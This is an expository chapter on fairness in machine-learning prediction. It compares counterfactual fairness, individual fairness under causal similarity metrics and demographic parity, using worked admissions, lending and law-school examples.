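To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues needed to know what each student's record would have been with a different race or sex. No survey records this, so they assumed the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data and used it to simulate students with their actual and counterfactual attributes. The Full predictor's distribution of predicted grades changed when race changed but hardly changed when sex did, because the fitted model had only a weak link from sex to GPA and LSAT score. The Unaware predictor showed a similar pattern but was closer to fair.

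This reverses the red-car result, in which leaving out race made the predictions less fair. In the law-school model, race affects first-year grades directly, as it affected success in the university example. A predictor given a student's race can reproduce that effect, while one without it can only approximate the effect through GPA and LSAT score. Whether deleting the protected attribute makes predictions more or less fair therefore depends on the causal model.

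The experiment relies on the causal model being correct. Kusner and colleagues ran the simulation only on Full and Unaware. Fair K needed no test under their assumptions, because race and sex do not affect K in the simulated world. They argue that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulated data whose true structure they know, and they treat checking the model as a separate task. The error figures come from real grades, but the results cannot show that Fair K or Fair Add would treat real students fairly if the model is wrong.

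Fair Add can go wrong because it uses residuals, which measure how far a student is from what is typical for their race and sex. It therefore attributes the whole average difference between groups to group membership. In the earlier example, it would remove the entire 14-point gap. That is correct only if group membership also caused the 4-point difference in preparation, for instance by leading to worse schooling.

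*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) reuses the data, inferring knowledge for Black and White students with the Level 2 method. Compared with an unconstrained predictor, Fair K had 8.6% more error and the paper's own method had 5.4% more. The paper's method also removed about 99% of the unfairness, by the paper's measure. It ranks a student's ordinary prediction among those for students of the same race with similar inferred knowledge, then replaces it with the average, across races, of the predictions at that rank. This keeps information from the student's record that Fair K discards.

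Generali Lince and colleagues warn that bias may persist if the inferred ability still carries information about race. They also define the counterfactual differently, keeping the student's ability the same but redrawing chance influences, such as a distracting neighbour during homework. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same survey with another causal model, which the LiNGAM algorithm fitted to the data. The same student may therefore have different counterfactuals in different papers, and a predictor that is fair by one paper's counterfactuals may be unfair by another's.

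### Two people, or one person in two worlds

Dwork and colleagues compare two real people and limit the difference in their treatment by the distance between them under a similarity metric. Kusner and colleagues instead compare a person's actual treatment with the treatment the same person would receive if their protected attribute were different, which requires a causal model.

Kusner and colleagues use the equation X = A + U to show why the comparisons can disagree. Two people with the same X but different values of A must have different values of U. Suppose both have X = 5, and the predictor reports U:

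| | A | U | X | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second person | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| First person, if A had been 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

An auditor who compares the two people sees equal values of X, different values of A and different predictions, and may suspect discrimination. But each person's prediction would have been the same with the other value of A. The predictions differ because the people differ in U. More generally, if the prediction is λU, two people with the same x and attributes a and a' get predictions that differ by λ(a' − a), even though the predictor is counterfactually fair to both.

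The applicants P and R are such a pair. Both scored 70, but R did so despite losing ten points, so a predictor based on preparation puts R ahead. Silva uses the same reasoning to answer Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who describe a law-school applicant with a disability that halves their study time. They worry that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this applicant as merely average. Silva assumes that nobody would score lower without the disability. If the applicant matches the score of someone without it, the applicant would then score at least as high as that person whether both had the disability or neither did. Any predictor that rises with a person's score in each case therefore rates the applicant at least as highly.

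Counterfactual fairness can also require a classifier to treat two real people alike, as individual fairness does. If the counterfactual twin of a person P has the same record as a real person Q, a classifier that sees only the records must treat P and Q alike to be counterfactually fair. Loftus and colleagues compare this to matching, a statistical method in which a similar person from another group stands in for someone's unobservable counterfactual. They point out that Dwork and colleagues constrain all pairs of people, while matching uses only the closest pairs. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) interprets counterfactual fairness as an instance of individual fairness, in which people are close if they have the same background variables but belong to different groups.

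*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) draws a sharper contrast, describing individual fairness as judging similarity in the real world. This description fits a feature distance, such as the difference between two scores, better than it fits the original theory. Dwork and colleagues leave the metric open, which allows one that adjusts scores for disadvantage.

### What the criterion leaves out

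Individual fairness leaves the choice of similarity metric open. Kusner and colleagues consider this both a strength and a weakness, because it makes the condition general but provides no unified way to define similarity.

Kusner and colleagues also suggest a link between individual and counterfactual fairness. If a prediction is a fixed function of certain variables W, we can define two people as similar when they have the same W, and require that similar people be treated equally. With a suitable W, such as the background variables, this rule is also counterfactually fair. But it doesn't specify how to treat people whose values of W are close but not identical.

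Counterfactual fairness has the same gap, because it constrains the treatment of twins but not of two people who are merely close. Suppose the university can infer preparation exactly and admits everyone whose preparation is at least 70. P and Q both get in, and so would their twins, so the rule is counterfactually fair, yet it always rejects an applicant whose preparation is 69.9. The university could also admit only applicants whose preparation, rounded to a whole number, is even. This rule would accept P and reject someone one point better prepared, but it would still be counterfactually fair because it treats twins alike.

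A Lipschitz condition with a suitable metric rules out both. In *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) prove that if a metric puts counterfactual twins at distance zero, any classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under it is also counterfactually fair. This holds because the condition allows no difference in treatment at distance zero. The converse is false, since the cutoff at 70 is counterfactually fair but its jump breaks the Lipschitz condition when the distance is the difference in preparation divided by 100.

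The equation X = U − 10A implies that P and Q should be at distance zero, but it doesn't determine the scale of the distance or the weight of any second background variable, such as perseverance.

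## Building a distance from a causal model

The Lipschitz condition needs a distance for every pair of people. In the admissions example, the causal model has so far given us only the distance between counterfactual twins, which is zero. Between 2023 and 2025, Ahmad-Reza Ehyaei, Golnoosh Farnadi, Samira Samadi and their co-authors extended the distance to all pairs. They describe each person by the background variables that the model infers from the person's record, leave out the protected attribute, and measure the distance between these descriptions.

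### Two requirements

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, set two requirements for a distance d between people:

- The distance between a person and each of their counterfactual twins is zero.
- A small change in a person's non-protected background variables moves the person only a small distance. Formally, for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that any change of size ε or less gives a distance below δ.

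The change in the second requirement propagates through the causal model. For example, a slight increase in someone's talent for education raises their education, and then everything that education affects.

The first requirement does little on its own. Suppose a university puts twins at distance 0 and all other pairs at distance 1. If it compares admission chances by total variation, the Lipschitz condition requires equal treatment for twins and permits any other differences, so the university could admit only applicants whose preparation rounds to an even number. The second requirement excludes this distance, because raising an applicant's preparation by a thousandth of a point would move the applicant from distance 0 to distance 1.

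A distance of zero between all people meets both requirements, although it forces the university to treat everyone alike. An earlier version of the definition excludes it by allowing a distance of zero only between twins (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2024, *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, a revision of *Causal Fair Metric*). But if a lender's model includes a background variable unrelated to repayment, such as musical talent, this stricter rule requires a nonzero distance between two equally reliable borrowers whenever their musical talent differs. The 2025 version lets the lender give that variable no weight.

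Either version can give a pseudometric but not a true metric, because P and P's twin have different records but are at distance zero. A twin of a twin is also a twin, so the possible records fall into families, and a causal metric measures the distance between these families. In the admissions example, each family contains the two records with the same preparation. If we write a record as (A, X), then (0, 70) and (1, 60) form one family, and (0, 80) and (1, 70) form another. P and Q belong to the first family and R to the second.

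### From records to background variables

The construction is simplest in an additive noise model, the typical case of Kusner and colleagues' Level 3, where subtraction recovers each background variable. The distance between two people then takes four steps:

1. For each recorded variable except the protected attribute, subtract the value that the equation predicts from the variable's causes. The remainder is the background variable.
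2. Keep the protected attribute as recorded.
3. Drop the protected attribute from the resulting list.
4. Measure the distance between the two people's remaining lists.

In symbols, this is

d(v, v') = d_U(π(g(v)), π(g(v'))),

where g performs the first two steps, π drops the protected attribute, and d_U is a distance between lists of background variables. Here are the first three steps for P, Q and R:

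| Applicant | Record (A, X) | After steps 1 and 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 70) | (0, 70) | 70 |
| Q | (1, 60) | (1, 70) | 70 |
| R | (1, 70) | (1, 80) | 80 |

This differs from fairness through unawareness, which never uses A. Here the university needs A in the first step to correct Q's and R's scores, and drops it afterwards.

The second step keeps the protected attribute, even though the third step drops it, because the attribute can have causes of its own, and then some twins have records that the original model cannot produce. In an example from the 2024 paper by Ehyaei and colleagues, V₁ is either −1 or 1, and V₂ = V₁ · U₂, where U₂ is either 0 or 1. The protected attribute is V₂, which can be −1, 0 or 1. Someone with the record (1, 1) has a twin with the record (1, −1). The equation produces that record only if U₂ = −1, which never occurs, so a distance defined only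 on the possible background variables cannot cover this twin. Ehyaei and colleagues solve the problem by removing the equation for the protected attribute and letting the attribute take any of its values.

The distance still compares people on causes of the protected attribute, such as the mother's race in Kusner and colleagues' example, unless the modeler also treats those causes as protected or gives them zero weight.

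In a linear model, the construction removes a sensitive direction, much like the FACE method of Mukherjee and colleagues. Changing A from 0 to 1 changes every applicant's record by (1, −10). Removing this same direction with FACE gave the difference in preparation. FACE needs groups of comparable people to find the direction, but here it can be calculated from the causal model's equations.

In a nonlinear model there may be no single direction to remove. One of the artificial models that Ehyaei and colleagues use in their experiments has a protected attribute S and two other variables:

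X₁ = 2S² + U₁ and X₂ = S − X₁² + U₂.

Changing S from 0 to 1 raises X₁ by 2 for everyone. It lowers X₂ by 3 for a person with U₁ = 0 and by 7 for a person with U₁ = 1. Removing only one person's direction of change would leave the other person at a nonzero distance from their own twin. The four steps handle both cases because they compute each person's background variables separately.

### Why there is no other way to build one

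The 2025 paper proves that, for additive noise models, the construction works if d_U is continuous where the distance is zero, so that tiny differences in background variables give tiny distances. It also proves that any distance that meets both requirements and obeys the triangle inequality must have this form, so it can depend only on the non-protected background variables.

P, Q and R are enough to show why. P and Q have the same preparation, so the first requirement puts them at distance zero. The triangle inequality then gives

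d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R) = d(Q, R)

and

d(Q, R) ≤ d(Q, P) + d(P, R) = d(P, R).

The two distances to R must therefore be equal. In general, replacing a person with one of their twins never changes their distance to anyone else. The same argument applies to the other person in the pair, so neither person's protected attribute can affect the distance between them.

Without the triangle inequality, the protected attribute can affect the distance. Suppose the university uses the difference in preparation but doubles it when both applicants have A = 1. This distance meets both requirements. It puts P and R ten points apart and Q and R twenty points apart, which violates the triangle inequality because the route from Q to R through P is only ten points long.

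The exception does not change which classifiers are fair. With the distances divided by 100, the Lipschitz condition, applied to Q and R alone, allows their chances to differ by 0.2. But Q must have the same chance as P, and P's chance may differ from R's by at most 0.1, so Q's chance may also differ from R's by at most 0.1. The same reasoning works for any distance that meets the two requirements, because total variation and the log ratio both obey the triangle inequality. Replacing each distance with the length of the shortest route between the two people therefore does not change which classifiers pass. The new distance still meets both requirements and also obeys the triangle inequality, so the second result applies to it.

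### An example with gender, education and income

Ehyaei and colleagues illustrate the difference between a feature distance and a causal metric with a model of gender G, education E and income I:

G = U_G

E = G + U_E

I = G + 2E + U_I

U_E and U_I are described as intrinsic talents for education and income. G is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the units are arbitrary. The feature distance adds the difference in education to the difference in income and ignores gender. Two people count as similar if this distance is less than 0.1.

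Consider a man with an education of 1 and an income of 1, written (M, 1, 1). To find his twin, one first computes his talents:

U_E = 1 − 1 = 0 and U_I = 1 − 1 − 2 × 1 = −2.

Setting G to 0 and recomputing gives

E = 0 + 0 = 0 and I = 0 + 2 × 0 − 2 = −2.

His twin is therefore (F, 0, −2). The feature distance between them is 1 + 3 = 4, which is 40 times the limit for similar people, even though they have the same talents.

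In the second comparison, the man's talent for education is 0.05 higher, so his education is 1.05 and his income is 1.10. The feature distance counts both effects and gives 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, which exceeds the limit, while the distance measured by talents is only 0.05.

The table includes these comparisons and one more, which is not in the paper. The causal distance adds the differences in the two talents.

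| Person compared with (M, 1, 1) | Talents (U_E, U_I) | Feature distance | Causal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| His twin, (F, 0, −2) | (0, −2) | 4 | 0 |
| Himself with slightly more talent for education, (M, 1.05, 1.10) | (0.05, −2) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Another man, (M, 2, 1) | (1, −4) | 1 | 3 |

The two distances differ because of the causal links. Ehyaei and colleagues also consider a model in which gender, education and income are independent. There the man's twin is (F, 1, 1), at feature distance zero, and a change of 0.05 in his talent for education gives a feature distance of 0.05. In that model, the feature distance is already a causal metric.

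The last row of the table shows that a causal distance can also be larger than a feature distance. The second man has one more unit of education than the first but the same income. The equations predict two more units of income from his extra education, so his talent for income is −4 instead of −2. The distance between the men is 1 + 2 = 3. The larger distance comes from comparing people by what the equations leave unexplained, not from gender, since both are men. A lender who cares about income regardless of its source might reasonably object.

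The lender can avoid this by computing what both people's records would have been with the same gender and then using the feature distance. As women, the two men would have the records (F, 0, −2) and (F, 1, −2), which are 1 apart. In this linear model, the resulting distance is

|ΔU_E| + |2ΔU_E + ΔU_I|,

where Δ means the difference between the two people. It depends only on talents and meets both requirements, so it is also a causal metric.

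However, this distance puts the man 0.15 from his slightly more talented self, as the ordinary feature distance did. This is compatible with the second requirement, which is only that the distance approach zero as the change does. The ordinary feature distance also meets that requirement in this model and fails only the first. The example of the amplified change therefore supports comparing talents directly, but the two requirements do not make it necessary.

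### Who counts as close

The ball around a person is the set of people within a given distance of them. An auditor can search the ball for somebody who gets a different decision, and some training methods do the same. Under a causal metric, the ball consists of several smaller balls, one around each twin.

For example, take everyone within two points of P:

| Distance | Scores with A = 0 | Scores with A = 1 |
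|---|---|---|
| Difference in scores | 68 to 72 | 68 to 72 |
| Difference in preparation | 68 to 72 | 58 to 62 |

Under the second distance, the ball around P has two parts, one around P's record and one around the record of P's twin, which is also Q's record. Q has the same ball. If the radius shrinks to zero, only P's and Q's records remain. An auditor who looked for P's neighbours by score would compare P with R and never reach Q.

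If the protected attribute is continuous, a person has a continuous range of twins, and the balls around them merge into a tube. In a simple linear model, the tube is a cylinder with the twins along its axis.

In their 2023 paper on adversarial perturbations, Ehyaei and colleagues describe the same kind of distance slightly differently. They keep the protected attribute in the distance but set the distance between all its values to zero. To see why this matters, suppose that someone instead puts the two groups at distance 1 and combines this with the other differences by taking the square root of the sum of squares. A ball of radius r then reaches the other group only if r is at least 1, and its radius there is

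√(r² − 1).

A ball of radius 0.5 contains nobody from the other group. Searching it would therefore reveal nothing about discrimination between the groups.

Different values of other categorical attributes, such as marital status, can remain a positive distance apart. A small enough ball then includes only people with the same marital status. The 2023 paper also allows an attribute to be partially protected, meaning that only some pairs of different values are at distance zero. For example, a law might forbid lenders from distinguishing between adults of different ages but allow them to distinguish adults from minors.

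### What the Lipschitz condition adds to counterfactual fairness

Any classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under a causal metric is also counterfactually fair, because the metric puts counterfactual twins at distance zero and the classifier must therefore treat them the same. This holds for any choice of weights and scale, which affect only how differently the classifier may treat people who are not twins. Counterfactual fairness does not limit those differences.

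To show that a counterfactually fair classifier can fail the condition, the 2023 paper uses a model in which the protected attribute S affects nothing. Its other two variables are

X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = X₁ + U₂,

and the classifier says yes when X₁ + X₂ exceeds 5. A person's twin has the same X₁ and X₂ and therefore gets the same answer, so the classifier is counterfactually fair. But two people with totals of 4.99 and 5.01 get opposite answers, even if their background variables are almost identical. This violation has no connection with S. The Lipschitz condition forbids sharp cutoffs under a causal metric just as it does under a feature distance, so a classifier can fail it without discriminating on the protected attribute. An auditor who finds a violation still has to check whether the protected attribute played any part.

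In an additive noise model, these facts imply that the classifiers that pass are those whose probabilities depend only on the non-protected background variables and change no faster than the distance allows. If the university's causal distance is the difference in preparation divided by 100, the chance of admission must be a function of X + 10A that changes by at most 0.01 per point. Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 predictors also use only background variables, but have no limit on how quickly they change.

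### When two distances conflict

Suppose the university divides both distances by 100. The score distance still requires equal chances for P and R, and the causal metric still requires equal chances for P and Q, so the choice of distance changes what the university may do.

A causally fair university that wants to favour better-prepared applicants has to use A. Suppose it used only the score and admitted applicants with probability h(X). An applicant with A = 0 and score X has a twin with score X − 10, and the two must have the same chance, so

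h(X) = h(X − 10)

for every score. The rule would repeat every ten points, giving the same chance to applicants with scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80. Apart from what happens within each ten-point stretch, the score would not matter.

A cautious university might try to satisfy both distances at once. This turns out to be almost useless when scores cover a range much longer than ten points:

1. The score distance puts applicants with equal scores at distance zero whatever their group, so the rule cannot use A.
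2. A causally fair rule that does not use A repeats every ten points.
3. Shifting one of two scores by a multiple of ten does not change that applicant's chance, and a suitable shift always brings the two scores within five points of each other.
4. The score distance allows a change of at most 0.01 per point, so the two applicants' chances differ by at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

One rule that reaches this limit gives applicants a chance of 0.50 if their score ends in 0. The chance rises steadily to 0.55 for scores that end in 5, then falls back to 0.50 at the next score that ends in 0. P, Q and R all get 0.50. An applicant who scores 35 has a better chance than one who scores 90.

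This makes the earlier suggestion of listing several defensible metrics and requiring the Lipschitz condition under all of them less useful for handling disagreement. If two metrics disagree about who is at distance zero, very few useful rules may satisfy both. A smaller disagreement can be more restrictive than a large one. If the disadvantage were two points instead of ten, the rule would have to repeat every two points, and chances could vary by at most 0.01. The restriction disappears only when the disadvantage is exactly zero and the two distances are the same.

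The severity comes from allowing no exceptions at distance zero. Suppose the university applies the causal condition strictly but lets gaps in admission probability exceed the score distance by up to 0.1. It can then admit people with probability equal to their preparation divided by 100, because two applicants' difference in preparation never exceeds their difference in scores by more than ten points. With a two-point disadvantage, a tolerance of 0.02 would be enough. A tolerance can therefore resolve the conflict, but it has to be as large as the correction for disadvantage, so a university that grants it is effectively following the causal metric.

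The score distance prevents one kind of discrimination. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) considers distances that ignore the protected attribute. With such a distance, the Lipschitz condition requires equal chances for two people who differ only in that attribute. Under certain assumptions about the causal structure, this rules out a direct effect of the attribute on decisions, meaning one that does not pass through any other recorded variable. The university therefore cannot mark down applicants for having A = 1. But Q's disadvantage passes through the test score, so the score distance does not correct it.

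Without such assumptions, the condition may not even detect direct discrimination. *Causal Fairness Analysis* uses the example of two companies that assign job candidates a hiring score. For both, the distance between two candidates is the difference in their aptitude test results.

At company A, the hiring score includes an extra point for one sex. An unobserved factor related to age happens to cancel this point, so a candidate's expected hiring score equals their test result. The Lipschitz condition therefore holds despite the direct discrimination.

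At company B, the hiring score depends only on how well candidates prepared, plus random noise. The test result, however, also reflects an age-related factor that is associated with sex. If a man and a woman have the same test result, one must have prepared better, and their expected hiring scores differ by 1. The condition therefore fails even though sex has no direct effect on the hiring score. Company B resembles a university that judges applicants by preparation and therefore treats P and R differently.

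A causal metric would not automatically solve company B's problem. Sex and the test result are associated at company B because they share a hidden cause, so changing a candidate's sex would not change the test result. Twins therefore have equal test results, and the metric has nothing to correct. Ehyaei and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the background variables are independent.

### The choice of norm and weights

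The equations determine each person's background variables, but someone still has to choose how to measure the distance between two people's variables. The 2025 paper assumes only that d_U is a norm, a general measure of the size of a difference, such as straight-line length or the sum of the absolute differences. In the 2024 paper, Ehyaei and colleagues assume that experts in the field supply a separate measure of dissimilarity for each background variable. These measures can be combined, for example by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

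The weights can change who counts as more similar. Suppose one person has talents (0.3, −2) and another has talents (0, −1.6). With equal weights, their distances from the man with talents (0, −2) are 0.3 and 0.4, so the first is closer to him. If talent for education counts double, the distances are 0.6 and 0.4, so the second is closer. Twins are at distance zero either way, so the causal model gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to the other.

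Separating the background variables makes the experts' task easier in one respect. In the records, a change in education also changes income, so an expert who weights both may count the same difference twice. Changing one background variable doesn't change the others, so the expert can consider each separately.

But background variables are harder to interpret than recorded features. U_I is the part of income that gender and education do not explain. Ehyaei and colleagues call it a talent, but in a real population it could also include luck, working hours and family connections. An expert on lending may understand what a given difference in income implies about repayment, yet have no basis for judging a difference in this mixture. Using the feature distance between two people's records after giving them the same gender would let the expert work with familiar quantities, but it would bring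 back the double counting.

Assuming a norm also affects how large a gap the classifier may create. Doubling a difference doubles its norm, and equal differences always have the same norm. So if ten points of preparation justify a gap of 0.1 in the chance of admission, they justify the same gap whether the scores are 50 and 60 or 80 and 90, and five points justify a gap of 0.05. The square root of the difference in preparation is not a norm, but it meets both of the original requirements and permits much larger gaps between people who are close together. Ehyaei and colleagues adopt the norm for simplicity, so their choice doesn't reflect a judgment about which gaps are fair.

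The scale is open as well, just as it was for the score distance.

If the norm comes from an inner product, as straight-line length does, the causal metric is a Mahalanobis distance between background variables. Gillen et al. and Olson et al. learn such distances from people's judgments, but apply them to recorded features. Such judgments could also supply the missing weights here, with the same risk that the judges share a bias.

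## What each kind of metric implies for groups

The Lipschitz condition requires a classifier to treat similar individuals similarly. The similarity metric determines whether such a classifier can still violate statistical parity by accepting the groups at different rates. In the admissions example, measuring similarity by scores permits such a gap, but measuring it by preparation does not.

### Equal rates for groups

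Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal rates of each outcome across groups. Dwork and colleagues relax this requirement by averaging the outcome distributions within each group and requiring the total variation distance between the two averages to be at most ε. With two outcomes, this distance is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates.

Exact parity has an attractive consequence. Someone who learns only a person's outcome learns nothing about the person's group, even if the classifier used a postcode or another stand-in for race. But Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which parity holds and individuals are still treated badly:

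- An employer who looks for talent only among finance students, as in the earlier example, can hire equal shares of both groups and still get the less talented members of the minority.
- A firm deliberately selects unqualified members of the minority, so that their poor record seems to justify discrimination later. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.
- An advertiser shows a product to equal shares of both groups, but picks minority members who are likely to want it and majority members who are very unlikely to. A click on the advertisement then strongly suggests that the person belongs to the minority.

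Parity fixes how many members of each group get an outcome but not which ones.

### The largest gap a metric permits

How far a classifier can depart from parity and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition depends on the earthmover distance between the two groups. This is the least average distance people must be moved to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For groups of equal size, it is the smallest average distance between partners over all ways of pairing each member of one group with a different member of the other. If the groups differ in size, one person can be split among several partners.

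Dwork and colleagues prove that, under total variation, the gap between two groups' acceptance rates is never larger than the earthmover distance between them. A short argument shows why:

1. Choose any pairing of the two groups. The gap between their acceptance rates is the average, over all pairs, of the difference between the partners' chances.
2. By the Lipschitz condition, the difference within each pair is at most the distance between the partners.
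3. The gap is therefore at most the average distance within pairs. This is true of every pairing, including the one with the smallest average.

If no two people are more than 1 apart, some fair classifier reaches the limit set by the earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues prove this with linear programming duality. Finding the most biased fair classifier and finding the pairing of the two groups with the smallest average distance are linear programs with the same optimal value. The restriction on distances is needed because acceptance rates cannot differ by more than 1, however far apart the groups are. For the log-ratio version of the condition, the earthmover distance is still an upper limit, but Dwork and colleagues leave open exactly when that version implies statistical parity.

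In the admissions example, suppose each group has three applicants, with preparation of 60, 70 and 80. Applicants with A = 0 score 60, 70 and 80, and applicants with A = 1 lose ten points and score 50, 60 and 70. The table gives the average distance within pairs, divided by 100, for two ways of pairing the applicants.

| Pairing | Score distance | Preparation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal preparation | 0.10 | 0 |
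| Equal scores where possible (the 80 goes with the 50) | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The groups' average scores are ten points apart, so no pairing brings the average score distance below 0.10. Under the score distance, the groups' acceptance rates can therefore differ by up to 0.10. Admitting applicants with probability X/100 produces this maximum gap, with rates of 0.70 and 0.60. Under the preparation distance, the best pairing has an average distance of zero, so every classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition accepts both groups at the same rate. The same holds for groups of any size, as long as preparation has the same distribution in both.

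### When a causal metric forces parity

A causal metric that obeys the triangle inequality depends only on people's non-protected background variables. If these variables are independent of the protected attribute, they have the same distribution in every group. One can then pair each person with someone from another group who has the same background variables and is therefore at distance zero. The earthmover distance between the groups is then zero, so every classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition also satisfies statistical parity.

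This result does not depend on the metric's weights or scale. Two experts who disagree about how much perseverance matters relative to preparation will allow different gaps in treatment between individuals, but both will require equal rates for the groups.

The metric also requires more than parity. Because people with the same background variables must get the same chances, both groups have equal acceptance rates even within a subset such as everyone whose preparation exceeds 70. This rules out the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm chooses the well prepared from one group and the badly prepared from the other.

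The independence assumption can fail, for example through confounding, in which a hidden cause affects both group membership and another variable. In the earlier example, average scores differ by 14 points, 10 from the test and 4 from preparation. Suppose the 4 points come from a region's history, which influenced both who lives there and how good its schools are. If the rest of the distribution has the same shape in both groups, the preparation distance permits a gap of up to 0.04, compared with 0.14 for the score distance. If group membership itself caused the 4 points, for instance through discrimination in schooling, a model that includes this effect would remove them too, and parity would return.

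Selection can also break the independence. Suppose preparation is spread evenly from 10 to 100 in both groups, but only people who score at least 60 apply. Applicants with A = 0 then have preparation between 60 and 100, with an average of 80. Those with A = 1 need preparation of at least 70, so their average is 85. If a university admits each applicant with probability equal to their preparation divided by 100, it will accept 80% of applicants with A = 0 and 85% of those with A = 1.

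Independent background variables do not guarantee zero distance between the groups if the protected attribute itself has causes. For example, a mother's race affects her child's race, so a metric that gives weight to the mother's race can put the groups at a positive distance. Silva likewise points out that a counterfactually fair predictor need not satisfy parity if it uses variables that come before the protected attribute.

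Parity may be unwelcome even when it does follow. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies parity in a model of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1973 data, the university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Comparisons within departments showed little sign of bias against women. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole population disappears or reverses within its parts. The overall gap would still count as unfair under counterfactual fairness if sex influenced the choice of department.

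### Is counterfactual fairness just parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that the two requirements are basically equivalent. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if background variables are independent of protected attributes. Their proof averages each person's predictions over the group, much as the pairing argument does.

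They also argue in the other direction, that any predictor with parity can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial modification, which is to treat the prediction itself as the background variable. Parity makes this variable independent of the protected attribute, and a predictor that outputs it does not change when the attribute does.

But this changes the causal model to suit the predictor. Suppose a university admits the best-prepared half of one group and the worst-prepared half of the other. Parity holds, but under the model X = U − 10A, changing any applicant's group would reverse the decision about them. Relabelling the decision as a background variable hides this without altering what would have happened to anyone had they been in the other group. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves, and that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness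 when someone else has fixed the model.

In a 2024 reply to them, Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simple unconfounded case but rejects the converse. His counterexample is a reasonable-looking predictor that measures how many standard deviations a person's score lies above or below their group's average. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, these standardized scores have the same distribution in each group, so parity holds.

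Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair depends on how a person's score in one group relates to the score the same person would have had in the other. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores. If ρ = 1, someone who is two standard deviations above average in one group would be equally far above average in the other. If ρ = 0.5, they would on average be only one standard deviation above, with about a 12% chance of being at least two above. Nobody can measure ρ, because each person's score is observed in only one group.

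The equation X = U − 10A assumes that every person has the same U in both worlds, which amounts to setting ρ to 1. Silva concludes that parity can lead to counterfactual fairness only with strong causal assumptions like this one. For causal metrics, this means that group data can show whether rates are equal but not which individuals are twins.

Rosenblatt and Witter returned to the law-school data to compare Kusner and colleagues' methods with a simple alternative that converts each person's rank within their group into the same rank in the whole population. They then tested for differences between four groups defined by race and sex, counting a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference.

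| Method | Prediction error (RMSE) | p-value for equal predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All variables, no fairness condition | 0.881 | below 10⁻¹⁷⁸ |
| Residuals (Fair Add) | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Rank within group | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| Inferred knowledge (Fair K) | 0.936 | 0.951 |

The rank method was more accurate than Fair K and met parity without a causal model. Fair Add was even more accurate but clearly failed parity. Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that Fair Add's residuals are not independent of race and sex. Silva objects that results from a wrong causal model can't be used to judge the definition of counterfactual fairness.

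Both points can be right, and together they suggest checking whether the background variables inferred for a causal metric differ between groups. Kusner and colleagues had already noted that, when a record determines these variables exactly, their model implies parity and the data can refute the model. If the metric is supposed to rest on independent background variables but the inferred values differ, at least one of its assumptions is false. Passing this check is weaker evidence, since Silva's standardized scores would pass it for every value of ρ.

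### Affirmative action by changing the comparison

A similarity metric may put two groups far apart, so that the Lipschitz condition permits very unequal rates. Dwork and colleagues consider a minority S that makes up 10% of the population and a metric based on something like credit scores. It divides people into two clusters that are far from each other. In a population of 1,000, the numbers would be:

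| | Low-credit cluster | High-credit cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 90 | 10 |
| Majority | 90 | 810 |

A lender shows a better loan offer to the high-credit cluster. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but 90% of the majority and only 10% of the minority see the better offer. A lender hostile to the minority could replace the worse offer with an insulting one, which would drive away most of the minority and few of the majority.

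Requiring parity as well leaves the lender almost no choice. If people in the same cluster must have the same chance of seeing the better offer, the groups' rates can be equal only if that chance is the same in both clusters, so the lender would have to ignore credit altogether.

Dwork and colleagues therefore relax the Lipschitz condition between the groups but keep it within each. Their procedure, which they call fair affirmative action, has two steps:

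1. Assign each minority member a random stand-in from the majority. The assignments must represent the majority evenly, treat similar minority members similarly, and keep the average distance between people and their stand-ins as small as possible.
2. Find the best fair classifier for the majority, taking into account the losses on the minority members whom each person represents. Treat each minority member as the classifier treats their stand-in.

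The result satisfies parity, up to a chosen tolerance, and the Lipschitz condition within each group. In the loan example, 90% of the stand-ins must come from the high-credit cluster. If the 10 minority members in that cluster all get stand-ins from it, each of the other 90 must have an 89% chance of getting one. A low-credit member of the minority then has an 89% chance of the better offer, while a low-credit member of the majority may have none. The procedure keeps such violations of the Lipschitz condition between groups as small as possible on average, but cannot avoid them when the groups are this far apart.

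Another approach is to change the metric. Dwork and colleagues observe that a metric may not reflect potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources. Comparing one of the strongest members of the minority with one of the strongest members of the majority may then be more appropriate than comparing people with similar records. They propose finding the metric closest to the original that makes the earthmover distance between the groups small. The Lipschitz condition then implies near-parity without an exception for affirmative action.

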